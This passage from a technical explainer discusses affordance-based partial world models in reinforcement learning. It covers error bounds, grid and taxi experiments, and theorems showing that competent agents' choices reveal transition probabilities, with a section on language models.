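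With $\gamma = 0.9$ and $R_{max} = 1$, the bound is $180\epsilon$, and the highest possible value is 10. An error of 0.01 therefore allows a loss of up to 1.8, and an error of 0.05 allows a loss of up to 9. Above an error of about 0.056, the bound exceeds 10 and guarantees nothing. This happens at a smaller error when the agent gives future rewards more weight. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the highest possible value is 100, and the bound exceeds that above an error of about 0.005.

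Losses of roughly this size can occur. Suppose a warehouse robot can choose between two aisles. The first is safe and gives a reward of 0.99 per step. The second gives 1 per step but runs past an open stairwell, and at each step the robot falls in with probability $\epsilon$ and receives no further reward. The intent is to stay in the aisle. An agent that assumes its intent is always achieved expects a return of 9.9 from the first aisle and 10 from the second, so it chooses the second.

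| Error $\epsilon$ | Bound on the loss | Actual loss beside the stairwell |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1.8 | 0.7 |
| 0.05 | 9 | 3.0 |
| 0.10 | 18 | 4.6 |

In other worlds the same errors cause almost no loss. Khetarpal and colleagues had an agent plan a route to the far corner of a grid where every move failed equally often. When the agent could use every move and treated the intents as fully accurate, it did nearly as well as an agent with the true model, whatever the failure rate, because the failures slowed all routes alike and didn't change which was best. The bound shows that the loss goes to zero as the intents become accurate, in a world of any size, but it is a poor estimate of the loss in a particular world, which depends mostly on whether the errors change the ranking of plans.

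Planning with routines improves the guarantee. The 2021 paper by Khetarpal and colleagues gives a bound of the same form for routines, if the rewards are known and the intents concern only where and when a routine ends. The discount between decisions covers the whole routine. If every routine takes five steps and the other numbers stay the same, the bound falls from $180\epsilon$ to about $29\zeta$, where $\zeta$ is the routine's distance from its intent. A longer routine has more chances to fail. If each of the five steps goes wrong 5% of the time and any slip spoils the result, $\zeta$ is about 0.23 and the bound is 6.5, which is still lower than the bound of 9 for single steps with the same error rate.

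The bound for intents about whole trajectories is much weaker because it multiplies the error by the number of states. With 500 states and $\gamma = 0.9$, it guarantees nothing once $\zeta$ reaches 1/9,000.

Another problem with the 2020 bound is that it takes $\epsilon$ to be the largest error over all state–action pairs, including moves into walls, which are at distance 1 from their intent. The theorem as written therefore guarantees nothing in a grid with walls. The obvious remedy is to drop such moves from the model, but the agent may then also drop moves it needs.

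### Too little data or too few actions

The second theorem in the 2020 paper is about an agent that learns its model from experience, but only for the pairs in its affordance set. It treats all other pairs as impossible. With probability at least $1-\delta$, according to Khetarpal and colleagues, its loss is at most

$$\frac{2R_{max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\left(2\gamma\epsilon + \sqrt{\frac{1}{2n}\ln\frac{2\,|\mathcal{AF}_\mathcal{I}|\,|\Pi_\mathcal{I}|}{\delta}}\right)$$

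Here $n$ is the number of samples for each pair, $|\mathcal{AF}_\mathcal{I}|$ is the number of pairs in the affordance set, and $|\Pi_\mathcal{I}|$ is the number of policies the agent might choose.

The fraction in front converts errors in single predictions into lost value, as before. The term $2\gamma\epsilon$ comes from the mismatch between intents and real outcomes. More data doesn't reduce it, which is a little odd, since an agent that learns from real outcomes should eventually predict them correctly. The term remains because the proof compares everything with an imaginary world in which all actions fulfil their intents.

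The square-root term is the sampling error, and a smaller affordance set reduces it. An agent that compares many policies using noisy estimates is likely to find one that looks good by luck. On the three-block table, nine moves in each of 13 arrangements allow $9^{13}$ policies, or about 2.5 trillion. If the agent considers only moves that work, there are 4,374. With $\delta = 0.05$, the logarithm is about 37 for the full model and 15 for the partial one, so the full model needs 2.4 times as many samples of each arrangement-move pair for the same sampling error. It also has 3.9 times as many pairs, so it needs about nine times as much data in total.

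The ratio is more informative than the absolute numbers, which are unrealistically large for a problem with three blocks. Even with the partial model, the agent would need about 310,000 samples of each pair to bring the sampling part of the bound down to 1 when $\gamma = 0.9$.

Khetarpal and colleagues interpret the theorem as a trade-off between *bias* and *variance*. Variance is the error that comes from having too little data for a flexible model, and bias is the error that remains because the model is too restricted. The proof builds on 2015 work by Nan Jiang and colleagues, who restricted the set of possible policies by lowering the discount factor, whereas an affordance set restricts the policies by removing actions. A small affordance set should therefore do better when data are scarce, and the agent can use a larger one as data accumulate.

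The formula has no term for the most obvious bias, which is that the agent can't use an action outside its set. In the appendix, Khetarpal and colleagues define the set of policies $\Pi_\mathcal{I}$ so that it always includes the truly optimal policy, even if that policy uses excluded actions. This adds at most one to the count of policies, but it doesn't help the agent, whose model has no entry for the excluded actions.

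Suppose a robot receives no reward on the ground floor and a reward of 1 per step upstairs, and the only way up is a lift that sticks one time in 50. All its other actions fulfil their intents exactly. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a robot that keeps trying the lift has an expected discounted return of about 9.0. If the tolerance is 0.01, the affordance set excludes the lift, so the robot stays downstairs and receives nothing. With unlimited data, there is no sampling error. If $\epsilon$ covers only the pairs in the set, it is 0 and the formula gives a maximum loss of 0. If $\epsilon$ also covers the lift, it is 0.02 and the formula gives a maximum loss of 7.2. The actual loss is about 9.0, so the formula is wrong in both cases.

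It is safer to split the loss into two gaps. The first is between the best policy overall and the best policy that uses only actions in the affordance set. The second is between that restricted policy and the one the agent learns. More data can shrink the second gap, but only a better affordance set can shrink the first, which can be as large as the highest possible value.

### What happened on the grids

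Khetarpal and colleagues measured the saving in computing time using *value iteration*, which applies the Bellman equation to every state repeatedly until the values stop changing. They ran it on square grids from 7 to 25 cells wide, some with a single open room and others with walls that restricted the paths. Moves failed half the time and took the agent to a random neighbouring cell. Planning with the affordance set was significantly faster, especially on grids more than 15 cells wide. However, they timed only the value iteration, so an agent that had to work out the affordance set first would save less.

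The next experiment tested the trade-off between bias and variance on a 19 × 19 grid with walls. A move's chance of success varied by location, from 0.1 to 1. The agent learned from trajectories of ten random moves each, then planned using only moves with a chance of success above a threshold. With 25 to 200 trajectories, a threshold in the middle of the range gave the smallest loss. A low threshold allowed many moves that the agent knew little about, and a high one removed moves that it needed. With more data, larger affordance sets became better, as the theory predicts.

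With at most 361 cells and four moves, the grid has up to 1,444 state–action pairs. Twenty-five trajectories give only 250 observations, so the agent has never tried most of the pairs. Even 200 trajectories give little more than one observation per pair on average.

Two features of the design probably exaggerate the benefit. First, Khetarpal and colleagues computed the affordance sets from the true transition probabilities, which gave the restricted agent reliable information about which moves succeed, while the unrestricted agent had to learn it. Second, the learned model treated all cells as equally likely outcomes of any state-action pair the agent had never tried. A planner could mistake an untried move for a chance to jump straight towards the goal, and removing the move from the affordance set prevents that mistake.

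In the box divided by a wall, Khetarpal and colleagues compared two kinds of neural network that predict the agent's next position. The baseline learned from every movement, while the affordance-aware network learned only from movements that their affordance classifier predicted would fulfil some intent, and made predictions only for those movements.

The baseline and affordance-aware networks reached a similar error in training, but their predictions near the wall differed. For a step of 0.2 away from the wall, two of the five baseline networks gave wrong or displaced predictions, while all the affordance-aware ones were nearly perfect. For a step of 0.75, longer than any in the training data, only one of the five baselines predicted well, while all the affordance-aware networks gave reasonable predictions. When the long step pointed into the wall, the baseline predicted that the agent would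 go through it, whereas the classifier correctly ruled the step out.

The likely reason is that the affordance-aware network had less to learn. Away from walls, the new position is the old position plus the step, with a little noise, and that rule works for a step of any length. The baseline had to learn both the rule and its exceptions. Khetarpal and colleagues also tried a very simple model that didn't take the agent's position as input and so couldn't represent the wall. Its average error in predicting the size of a step was 0.065 when it was trained on all the data and 0.038 when the classifier removed the blocked steps.

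The system still has to represent the wall, and here the classifier does so. If the classifier wrongly allowed a step into the wall, the network would probably predict that the agent passes through. The experiment had only five runs of each kind, and the predictions were judged mostly by eye, so it is better evidence that splitting the task between the classifier and the network can work than of how much it usually helps.

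### Where the restriction helps

The 2021 taxi experiment separates two uses of an affordance set. An agent can use the set while learning, to decide which routines to try and which results to learn from, or while planning, to decide which routines to consider. Khetarpal and colleagues compared the full set of 37,500 state–option pairs, a hand-built set of 4,000, and a set of 25,000 that leaves out only the routines for driving to a square. They measured how often the taxi delivered its passenger to the right place.

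Restricting the learning to the set of 4,000 pairs greatly reduced the experience the agent needed, even when it considered every routine while planning. Restricting the learning to the set of 25,000 made no significant difference. Restricting only the planning didn't improve the success rate, whichever set the agent used. The agent learned fastest when it used the set of 4,000 for both learning and planning.

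This seems to conflict with the result on the 19 × 19 grid, where the agent learned from random moves and restricting only its planning to the affordance set helped. The results probably differ because the bad predictions were in different places. On the grid, the agent estimated each pair separately, so excluding the pairs it knew least about left it with better predictions on average. In the taxi experiment, unrestricted learning spread the agent's experience over 37,500 pairs, only about a tenth of which were in the useful set. Its predictions for the useful routines were poor, and excluding the other routines from planning couldn't improve them.

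Success rate also doesn't measure speed. Value iteration considers every available routine, so a shorter list saves time but doesn't let it look further ahead. But a search with a fixed number of simulations can find different plans when the list is shorter.

The agent could also learn the affordance set while learning the model. The classifier's threshold determined the size of the set, and smaller sets led to faster learning, down to the set of 2,000 pairs. This speedup wasn't guaranteed, since a classifier that is still learning might easily have excluded a routine the taxi needed.

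The designers reduced this danger by choosing the intents well. Every trip starts and ends at a marked square, so eight routines are enough. If passengers could wait anywhere on the grid, the same routines would not reach most of them. The experiment therefore shows what a restriction can save when it excludes nothing important.

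## Why a competent agent must contain a partial model

The grid and taxi agents had world models because their designers gave them one to train. Many capable agents have no such component. An agent that learns purely by trial and error can map observations directly to actions, with no part designed to predict the next state. In *Intelligence without Representation* (1991), the roboticist Rodney Brooks argued that agents of this kind could produce all intelligent behaviour. He held that the world is its own best model, so an agent can look at the world when it needs to instead of storing a description of it.

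The 2025 theorem by Richens and colleagues challenges this view for agents that are competent at a wide enough range of multi-step goals. Anyone who knows which action such an agent would choose for each goal can calculate the approximate transition probabilities of its environment. In 2026 Khetarpal and colleagues adapted the proof to agents that are competent on most tasks rather than all, and only with the actions their situation affords.

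Richens and colleagues point out that the *good regulator theorem*, which Roger Conant and Ross Ashby published in 1970, proves much less than this, although people often cite it for the same conclusion. It shows that, under strong assumptions, an agent that keeps its surroundings as orderly as possible must follow a deterministic policy. Conant and Ashby counted the policy itself as a model, so even a heater that is always on would count as having one.

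### Ranking actions is not enough

Suppose a robot only has to open a door with its next action, and it can press button A or button B. The best robot presses the more reliable button. If it presses A, an observer learns that A is at least as reliable as B, but not whether A works 99% of the time or 1%. Richens and colleagues proved that even if an agent performs perfectly on every goal that depends only on the next state, its policy puts no limit on any single transition probability. Such *myopic* agents only have to rank their actions, so Brooks could be right about them.

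An agent that maximizes one ordinary reward over time reveals a little more. *How much information does an optimal policy contain about…*, an explainer of a mathematical paper, explains that if every possible world is equally likely beforehand, the optimal policy for almost any reward carries $|S|\log_2|A|$ bits of information about the world, where $|S|$ is the number of states and $|A|$ the number of actions. With 13 states and nine actions, as on the three-block table, that is about 41 bits. This is just enough to record the best action in each state. Recording the exact transition probabilities would take infinitely many bits, because they are real numbers.

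An agent's choices reveal a probability only if those choices depend on how that probability compares with a known value. Richens and colleagues set up this comparison with tasks that repeat the same action many times, which is why their theorem needs multi-step goals.

### What the partial theorem assumes

Each step of a task in the 2026 theorem requires the agent to take a particular abstract action, get a particular outcome from the action it has just taken, or eventually reach a given state by any route. Khetarpal and colleagues write these tasks in *linear temporal logic*, a notation for statements about what happens next and what happens eventually. A task can also offer alternatives. In one example, providing dinner means either ordering a delivery and collecting it, or buying groceries, preparing a meal and serving it. The depth of a task is the number of steps in its longest alternative,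 so dinner has depth three.

The theorem measures competence by regret:

$$R(\pi, T) = \max_{\pi'} P_{\pi'}(T) - P_{\pi}(T)$$

Here $P_\pi(T)$ is the probability that an agent with policy $\pi$ completes task $T$. If the best possible agent provides dinner 95% of the time and this one manages 88%, its regret is 0.07. The best agent in this comparison has the same affordances, so a robot with no phone or internet access loses nothing by being unable to order a delivery. An agent is $(n, \zeta, \delta)$*-optimal* if, for tasks of depth up to $n$,

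$$\Pr\big(R(\pi, T) > \zeta\big) < \delta$$

With $\zeta = 0.1$ and $\delta = 0.1$, the agent must come within ten percentage points of the best possible success rate on more than 90% of tasks. Richens and colleagues set a stricter condition, requiring an agent with *failure rate* $f$ to succeed at least $1-f$ times as often as the best agent on every goal up to the given depth.

The world must also meet some conditions. It must be possible to get from any state to any other, and at least one state must afford two different actions. Transition probabilities must stay the same over time and across tasks, so only the goals vary, and it makes no difference whether an affordance is distribution-robust. The agent must be deterministic, meaning that it always makes the same choice given the same task and history. Whether it fails badly at one task must also be independent of how it does on the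 others.

If these conditions hold, the policy determines an estimate $\hat{P}(s' \mid s,o)$ for every pair in the affordance set. It need not determine anything about other pairs, so the recovered model is partial. Restricting the result to the affordance set took little new mathematics, because Richens and colleagues already estimated each transition separately, from a small set of tasks about that transition alone. A more substantial change is that the agent may now fail some of those tasks.

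### A bet that reveals a probability

Suppose a gripper succeeds in lifting a slippery block 70% of the time. An outsider could find this out by giving the robot the following task. The robot first moves a green block either left or right. It then tries to lift the slippery block ten times, returning everything to the same position after each try. If it moved the green block left, it completes the task when at most six lifts succeed, and if it moved the green block right, when more than six succeed.

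The green block has nothing to do with the lifting. Moving it is a way of placing a bet, and afterwards the robot can't improve its chances, because each lift succeeds with the same probability $p$. The number of successes $X$ therefore follows the binomial distribution:

$$\Pr(X = r) = \binom{n}{r}\, p^r (1-p)^{n-r}$$

The outsider repeats the question with other limits $k$ in place of six. For $p = 0.7$ and $n = 10$, the two bets have these chances of success:

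| Limit $k$ | At most $k$ succeed | More than $k$ succeed | Better bet |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.047 | 0.953 | more than 4 |
| 5 | 0.150 | 0.850 | more than 5 |
| 6 | 0.350 | 0.650 | more than 6 |
| 7 | 0.617 | 0.383 | at most 7 |
| 8 | 0.851 | 0.149 | at most 8 |

An optimal robot switches from right to left between $k = 6$ and $k = 7$. The first limit at which it bets on "at most" is the median of the distribution, and the median of a binomial distribution is within one of $np$. Here the median is 7, so the outsider estimates $p$ as 7/10. The estimate happens to be exactly right, but any $p$ between about 0.645 and 0.742 would have led to the same switch.

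The robot has to bet before it lifts anything, so it can't test the gripper first. Brooks's advice to consult the world itself doesn't help with this task.

A less competent robot may switch a little early or late. At $k = 7$, betting on "more than 7" reduces the robot's chance of success from 0.617 to 0.383, a regret of 0.234. A robot with $\zeta = 0.1$ can make that mistake only as one of its rare failures. For a robot with $\zeta = 0.25$, the same bet is acceptable, so the estimate may be 0.8.

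The rare failures that $\delta$ allows can happen at any limit. Suppose the robot bets correctly except at $k = 2$, where it bets on "at most 2". An outsider who looked only for the first "at most" bet would estimate $p$ as 0.2. Khetarpal and colleagues instead pick the switching point that disagrees with the fewest bets. Here that point is still between 6 and 7, and it disagrees only with the bet at $k = 2$.

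### How large the error can be

The error bound has two parts. The first, which Khetarpal and colleagues call the characteristic error, covers switches that are early or late because of tolerable regret:

$$\phi = \frac{1}{2}\sqrt{\frac{1+\zeta}{n(1-\zeta)}}$$

It comes from Chebyshev's inequality, which limits how much of a distribution can lie far from its mean. If a robot bets on "more than $k$" and its regret is at most $\zeta$, the chance of more than $k$ successes must be at least $(1-\zeta)/2$, so $k$ can't be far above the mean, $np$.

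The second part covers the rare failures. To move the fitted switch by $\Delta$ places, at least half the bets must be wrong in some stretch of $\Delta$ or more next to the correct switch. If each bet is wrong independently with probability $\delta$, this happens in a stretch of length $l$ with probability at most $\rho^l$, where $\rho = 2\sqrt{\delta(1-\delta)}$. Adding up the probabilities for all lengths from $\Delta$ upwards gives at most $\rho^\Delta/(1-\rho)$. A shift of $\Delta$ places changes the estimate by $\epsilon = \Delta/n$, so the full bound is

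$$\Pr\Big(\big|\hat{P}(s' \mid s,o) - P(s' \mid s,o)\big| \ge \phi + \epsilon\Big) \le \frac{\rho^{n\epsilon}}{1-\rho}$$

With $n = 100$, $\zeta = 0.1$ and $\delta = 0.1$, the characteristic error is about 0.055. Here $\rho = 0.6$, so the chance that the error exceeds this value by 0.1 is at most $0.6^{10}/0.4$, or about 0.015.

| Repetitions $n$ | Task depth | Characteristic error $\phi$ | Bound on the chance of exceeding $\phi$ by 0.1 |
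|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 21 | 0.175 | no guarantee |
| 50 | 101 | 0.078 | 0.19 |
| 100 | 201 | 0.055 | 0.015 |
| 200 | 401 | 0.039 | 0.0001 |

The theorem uses $n$ for the depth of the task, but the proof uses it for the number of repetitions. Each repetition takes two steps, an action and its outcome, and the first move adds one more, so 100 repetitions require competence at depth $2n + 1 = 201$. An agent that is competent only up to depth 100 can manage 49 repetitions. Its characteristic error is then 0.079, and the bound on the probability of exceeding that by 0.1 is about 0.20.

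The proof bounds errors in each direction separately, so the chance of an error in either direction could be twice the figure in the table. That figure also applies to only one transition at a time. On the three-block table, 30 moves work, and with $n = 100$ the chance that at least one of the 30 estimates is this far off could be as high as 0.9. The proof also needs $\zeta$ to be below ½, but the theorem doesn't state this condition. Without it, a robot with a third option could sometimes refuse both bets, fail for certain, and still stay within its permitted regret.

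However, the formula for the characteristic error is pessimistic. If the gripper works exactly half the time and $n = 100$, a robot with $\zeta = 0.1$ and no rare failures must make its first "at most" bet at a limit of 49, 50 or 51. Its estimate is then off by at most 0.01, while the formula allows an error of 0.055.

### Random choices and hidden states

Richens and colleagues assumed in their theorem that the agent is deterministic and sees the full state of the world. Cifuentes (2026) removed both assumptions, under certain conditions, in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*.

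An agent may choose at random as long as its failure rate $f$ is below ½. At ½ it could toss a coin for every bet and still win at least half as often as the best agent, so the outsider would learn nothing from its bets. Below ½ it has to favour the better bet when the difference is large, so the outsider looks for the limit at which the agent's preference changes. The estimate is less precise than for a deterministic agent. With $p = 0.5$, $n = 100$ and $f = 0.1$, the error is at most 0.079, compared with 0.053. Cifuentes still assumes that the agent meets its failure rate on every relevant task. The 2026 theorem allows exceptions, so this result doesn't automatically extend it to random agents.

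The result for hidden states applies even to a robot in total darkness that can't tell where it is or whether a lift has succeeded. The robot only needs to know the probability that determines which bet is better. It can then place that bet and act at random, because given unlimited time it will complete all the required lifts by chance, though it may never know that it has.

The proof works only because the goals refer to the true state of the world and taking a long time carries no penalty. If goals referred to what the robot observes, a robot in the dark could be optimal without knowing anything about the world. The proof also doesn't cover a robot with poor cameras and a deadline, and Cifuentes thinks the result might fail if tasks rewarded speed.

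Cifuentes also found simpler bets, which compare a run of successes with a run of failures. If a lift works 70% of the time, the probability is 0.343 for three successes in a row, 0.3 for one failure, and 0.24 for four successes in a row. An optimal robot therefore prefers a bet on three successes to a bet on one failure, but prefers a bet on one failure to a bet on four successes. Those two choices alone show that the lift's success probability $p$ is between 0.68 and 0.72.

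These bets work less well with the 2026 definition of competence. A robot that bets on one failure when it should have bet on three successes has a regret of only 0.043, which is acceptable if $\zeta = 0.1$. Longer runs are less likely, so both bets soon have a chance of success below 0.1, and then neither can exceed the permitted regret. Richens and colleagues instead measure failure as a fraction of the best achievable chance, so a wrong bet can still count as a failure when both chances are small.

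### One mistaken belief can cause many failures

The least realistic premise of the 2026 theorem is probably that failures are independent. Suppose a lift works 70% of the time, but the robot consistently acts as if it worked 79% of the time. With $n = 1{,}000$, the robot should switch at about 700 but switches at about 790. Its regret exceeds 0.1 on nearly 90 bets in a row, or about 9% of the bets on this lift, which is within $\delta = 0.1$.

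The estimate is then 0.79, an error of 0.09. According to the theorem, the chance of an error this large is less than one in a thousand trillion, but this robot makes it every time. Independent failures would be scattered along the scale and would hardly move the fitted switch, but failures that come from one mistaken belief all fall next to the switch.

It is also unclear what the probability $\delta$ refers to, since a deterministic agent either fails a given task or doesn't. If $\delta$ is the share of all tasks that the agent fails, the agent could lose every bet about one lift and still count as competent, because those bets are a tiny fraction of all tasks. Khetarpal and colleagues avoid this by assuming that the chance of failure is at most $\delta$ for any given task. This might be the chance that training left the agent weak at that task. But if training gives the agent a wrong idea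 of how slippery a block is, the error will affect all the bets on lifting it.

The robot in this example still contains a model, but the model is wrong. Richens and colleagues show that their proof also works if the agent is competent by the standards of its own beliefs instead of in the real world, in which case the outsider recovers those beliefs. They are what one needs to predict what the robot will do, but planning with the recovered model requires the real probabilities, which the outsider can recover only if the agent is competent in the real world. Older *representation theorems*, such as Leonard Savage's, also let one infer an agent's beliefs from its choices, but they rely on stronger assumptions about rationality and don't show that the agent has learned anything about its actual environment.

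### Deep tasks in a world that resets

Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026) prove in *World Models in Pieces* that an imperfect agent can't be competent at every depth. Their result applies to deterministic agents that choose their actions from the current state and the goal. If such an agent isn't optimal, then for any failure rate below 1 there is some goal on which it does worse. Suppose a robot takes a route that works 90% of the time when another works 95% of the time. On a task that needs one trip, it does almost as well as possible. On a task that needs 50 trips without a failure, it succeeds only about 7% as often as a robot that takes the better route.

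Richens and colleagues prove that even an agent with a high failure rate must have a very accurate model if it can keep to that rate at great depth. An agent with an inaccurate model will therefore exceed the rate at some depth. Lu and colleagues certify individual transitions so that they don't have to rely on the agent being competent at everything.

The bets are much easier than most tasks of the same depth. The better bet always has at least an even chance of success, however many repetitions it involves, and the robot has only one real decision to make. A robot that could never assemble a wardrobe in 201 steps might still be good at betting on 100 lifts, provided it can keep going. Richens and colleagues note that their proof requires competence at only a small set of such tasks. The depth of the tasks therefore isn't a decisive objection, but competence on the bets has to be tested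 directly, not inferred from success at ordinary jobs.

A world that resets may be harder to find. If a robot breaks a wine glass while trying to carry it, the robot can't return to the original state and try again. We could treat all intact glasses as the same state, but that requires 100 glasses and a decision about which differences between them don't matter. Transition probabilities can also drift. If the gripper wears out during the 100 lifts, no single $p$ describes all of them.

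Khetarpal and colleagues assume that some policy can reach any state from any other, but they don't require that policy to use only affordances. The partial version of the theorem needs the stronger premise that the agent can return using the actions it is competent with. If the affordances include stacking a block but not taking it off again, the robot can stack the block once but has no reliable way back to repeat it.

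### What the theorem adds to the definition of an affordance

A partial model of affordances is somewhat circular. An action is an affordance only if its outcome is close to its intent, so someone who knows the intents and the affordance set already has a good prediction for every pair in the set, without using any bets. For example, if the tolerance is 0.1 in total variation distance, the intent gives the probability of each outcome to within 0.1.

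The theorem often gives less precise estimates than this. The 2026 paper uses $\zeta$ both for the tolerance of an affordance and for the agent's permitted regret. The formula improves on the intent only when the characteristic error is below the tolerance. If the tolerance and regret are both 0.1, this takes at least 31 repetitions. If both are 0.01, it takes at least 2,551 repetitions, or a task depth of 5,103.

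Affordances are also a difficult case for the bets. When the intent is a definite outcome, an affordance usually succeeds with a probability close to 1, where small differences are hard to detect. With ten repetitions, an optimal robot makes the same bets for every success probability above 0.933. With 100 repetitions, that threshold is 0.993, so the bets still don't show whether an action fails once in 200 tries or never.

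By definition, whether an action is an affordance depends on the world and the intent, not on what the agent knows about them. The theorem, however, shows that a competent agent's policy contains this information, even if nobody has given the agent the intents or the affordance set.

With enough repetitions, the recovered probabilities also distinguish actions that the definition groups together. At a tolerance of 0.1, a lift that works 91% of the time and one that works 99% of the time are both affordances. The first has a 39% chance of working ten times in a row, and the second has a 90% chance. A planner that used the intents as its model would treat the two as equally good.

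So the theorem adds little to what a designer with accurate intents already knows, but it adds more when the intents are rough or the designer doesn't know which actions the agent has mastered.

### A model in the policy and a model in use

Suppose an engineer measures the gripper, calculates the right bet for every limit $k$, and stores only the list of bets in the robot. The robot then bets perfectly. An outsider can work out from the list that lifts succeed about 70% of the time, but nothing in the robot does that calculation, and the robot doesn't use the number for anything else.

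Richens and colleagues acknowledge this limit. They prove that the policy encodes a world model, in their broad sense of the term, but do not claim that the agent plans with it or knows about it in any deeper sense. *How much information does an optimal policy contain about…* is more cautious. It argues that information in an agent's actions must have some counterpart inside the agent, but says this is a long way from showing that the counterpart deserves the name "world model".

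The list of bets would be a poor way to build a general agent. The agent would need a separate list for each transition and more lists for other kinds of task, and the number of possible tasks grows enormously with depth. Storing the probabilities once and calculating each choice from them would be far more efficient, so it is plausible that a general agent of limited size uses something like a model. But this is an argument about efficiency, and the theorem doesn't limit the agent's size or the time it takes to choose.

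The dispute with Brooks is therefore only partly settled. Brooks denied that intelligent behaviour needs explicit representations, and a policy can contain transition probabilities without representing them explicitly. Richens and colleagues rule out only a general agent whose behaviour contains no information about how the world works.

They also conclude that there is no "model-free path" to general agents. In reinforcement learning, however, a method is usually called model-free if it doesn't build a separate predictor, and the theorem doesn't rule out such methods. If one of them produced a sufficiently general agent, the agent's policy would contain the model.

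The distinction matters more for predicting how the agent will behave in a new situation than for planning with the recovered model. An outsider can read off the probabilities and give them to a separate planner, whether or not the agent ever used them. But an agent that calculates its choices from a model may adapt when it learns that the block is wet, while a robot with a list of bets will keep placing the same ones.

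### Language models

Khetarpal and colleagues say their result is about agents that achieve "language-conditioned" intents, but the tasks are formulas of temporal logic, and language appears in neither the theorem nor its proof. The theorem applies to a language model only if someone puts the tasks into words and the model understands them.

The bets can be stated entirely in the logic, but they become very long. The ten-lift bet lists every possible order of successes and failures, which makes 1,024 sequences, and with 100 lifts there are about $10^{30}$. A sentence can express the same task in a few dozen words, but using one means assuming that the agent interprets it correctly. If the agent changes its bet when someone rephrases the task, each wording gives a different estimate. And if the prompt mentions that the gripper works 70% of the time, the bets may only show that the model picked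 up that figure from the prompt.

No language model is known to meet the premises. Khetarpal and colleagues don't test whether any does, and testing this outside a simulator would be hard because regret depends on the best achievable success rate, which nobody knows for most real tasks.

Other researchers cite the theorem to support world models without claiming that today's agents satisfy it. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) cites Richens and colleagues as proof that general agents need world models, but says the language environments these agents operate in still lack a general-purpose one. *Agentic Cognitive Depth* (2026) describes the world models of current language-model agents as implicit and fragmented, with pieces spread across prompts, model weights, tools and controller code. This is compatible with the theorem, which concerns the whole system's policy. If a language model calls a physics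 simulator before it bets, the recovered world model may come mostly from the simulator.

A language model that bet badly could still have a good world model, since it might know that the gripper works 70% of the time but make a mistake in the binomial arithmetic. Richens and colleagues make the same point about agents that know their environment but plan poorly. A more direct test for language models is to ask them to predict the next state. *From Word to World* (2025) did this in text-based environments and found strong evidence that language models can serve as world models, though their reliability depended on how complex the environment was and how much of the relevant behaviour the training data covered.

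## How to read a partial model from an agent's choices

The proof by Richens and colleagues can also be used as a test, because anyone who can set an agent the right tasks can follow the proof's steps. The tester only needs to see the agent's first move in each task, so the test works even when the agent's inner workings are hidden.

### Finding the switching point

To estimate the probability $p$ that an action in a given state has a given outcome, the tester does the following:

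1. Choose a number of repetitions $n$ and two opening moves that will serve as bets.
2. Set the either-or task with the limit $k = 1$. One opening move commits the agent to at most $k$ successes in $n$ tries, and the other to more than $k$.
3. Note the opening move and stop the agent there.
4. Raise $k$ by one and ask again, until the agent first bets on "at most $k$". Call this limit $k^*$.
5. Estimate $p$ as $(k^* - \tfrac{1}{2})/n$.

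Because the agent stops after its opening move, a bet on 100 lifts doesn't require a single lift.

For the gripper that lifts a slippery block 70% of the time, $k^*$ is 7 when $n = 10$, so the formula gives 0.65. Subtracting the half makes the estimate worse here, but with 100 repetitions it changes the estimate by only 0.005.

A full model requires this procedure for every combination of state, action and outcome. With 20 states and five actions there are 2,000 combinations, so 100 repetitions could mean 200,000 tasks. Richens and colleagues suggest a binary search, which starts with the middle limit and discards half of the remaining limits after each answer. That takes about seven tasks per combination, or 14,000 in all, but one mistaken answer can send the search into the wrong half permanently. If the agent has occasional lapses, it is safer to collect all the answers and fit the switching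 point to them, as in the 2026 proof. A partial model also requires fewer tasks. On the three-block table, the tester can skip the 87 state–action pairs in which the move doesn't work.

Richens and colleagues also give a simpler algorithm, which uses bets on unbroken runs like those that Cifuentes later analysed. The tester first asks the agent to choose between one success and one failure, which shows whether $p$ is above ½. If it is, the tester offers $n$ successes in a row against one failure, then against two failures in a row, and so on. For the gripper, ten successes in a row has probability 0.028, two failures 0.09 and three failures 0.027. An optimal robot therefore switches to betting on the successes when the alternative is three failures. The tester solves $p^{10} = (1-p)^{2.5}$ and gets 0.72.

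### Recovering a model from imperfect agents

Richens and colleagues tested the simpler algorithm on a randomly generated world with 20 states and five actions, in which each action had at most five possible outcomes. Their agents learned from random walks of 500 to 10,000 steps, with ten agents for each length. Each agent estimated the transition probabilities from its own walk and planned with them, but the algorithm had access only to the agent's choices. Because every agent was built to use a model, the experiment tests whether the algorithm can recover a known model, so it doesn't show whether an agent built without one has one anyway.

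| Steps of training | Error at depth 10 | Depth 50 | Depth 100 | Depth 600 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.171 | 0.157 | 0.156 | 0.155 |
| 2,000 | 0.111 | 0.077 | 0.074 | 0.072 |
| 10,000 | 0.066 | 0.034 | 0.032 | 0.031 |

The table gives the average error in the recovered probabilities. For any one agent, deeper tasks reduce the error at first, but increasing the depth beyond about 100 makes almost no difference. The remaining error probably comes from the agent's own estimates. A walk of 10,000 steps gives about 100 observations per state–action pair, and an estimate of a probability of 0.2 from 100 observations is off by about 0.03 on average.

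The main result of the experiment is that the average error fell roughly as one over the square root of goal depth, the same rate as in the theorem. Goal depth here is the greatest depth an agent could handle with an average regret of at most 0.04, where regret is the shortfall from the best achievable chance of success, as a fraction of that chance. Agents with more training could handle deeper goals. The curve therefore shows that agents that could handle deeper goals had better models. It doesn't show that a tester can keep improving the estimate of one agent's model by giving that agent ever deeper goals.

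At every depth, every agent failed some goals completely, with a regret of 1. The theorem guarantees nothing about such agents, yet the algorithm still recovered good models from the better-trained ones. One reason is that a small mistake can cause total failure on a deep bet. Suppose an outcome has a probability of 0.5 and the agent believes it is 0.6. The agent will bet on 100 successes in a row over 56 failures in a row. The failures are about 18 trillion times as likely, so its regret is almost 1.

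### Certifying one transition at a time

An imperfect agent can't be competent at every depth, because small shortfalls compound when a task repeats a goal. Lu and colleagues therefore ask which individual transitions the agent has mastered.

The method uses goals that *isolate* a transition, meaning that the best achievable chance of success depends only on that transition's probability. For example, "Lift the slippery block exactly seven times in ten tries" isolates the lift because the robot has unlimited time to return to the starting position. "Lift the block and put it on the blue one" doesn't isolate it, because success also depends on how well the robot stacks.

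The agent has to choose between exactly $r$ successes in $n$ tries and exactly $r+1$. The ratio of the two probabilities is

$$\frac{\Pr(X = r+1)}{\Pr(X = r)} = \frac{n-r}{r+1}\cdot\frac{p}{1-p}$$

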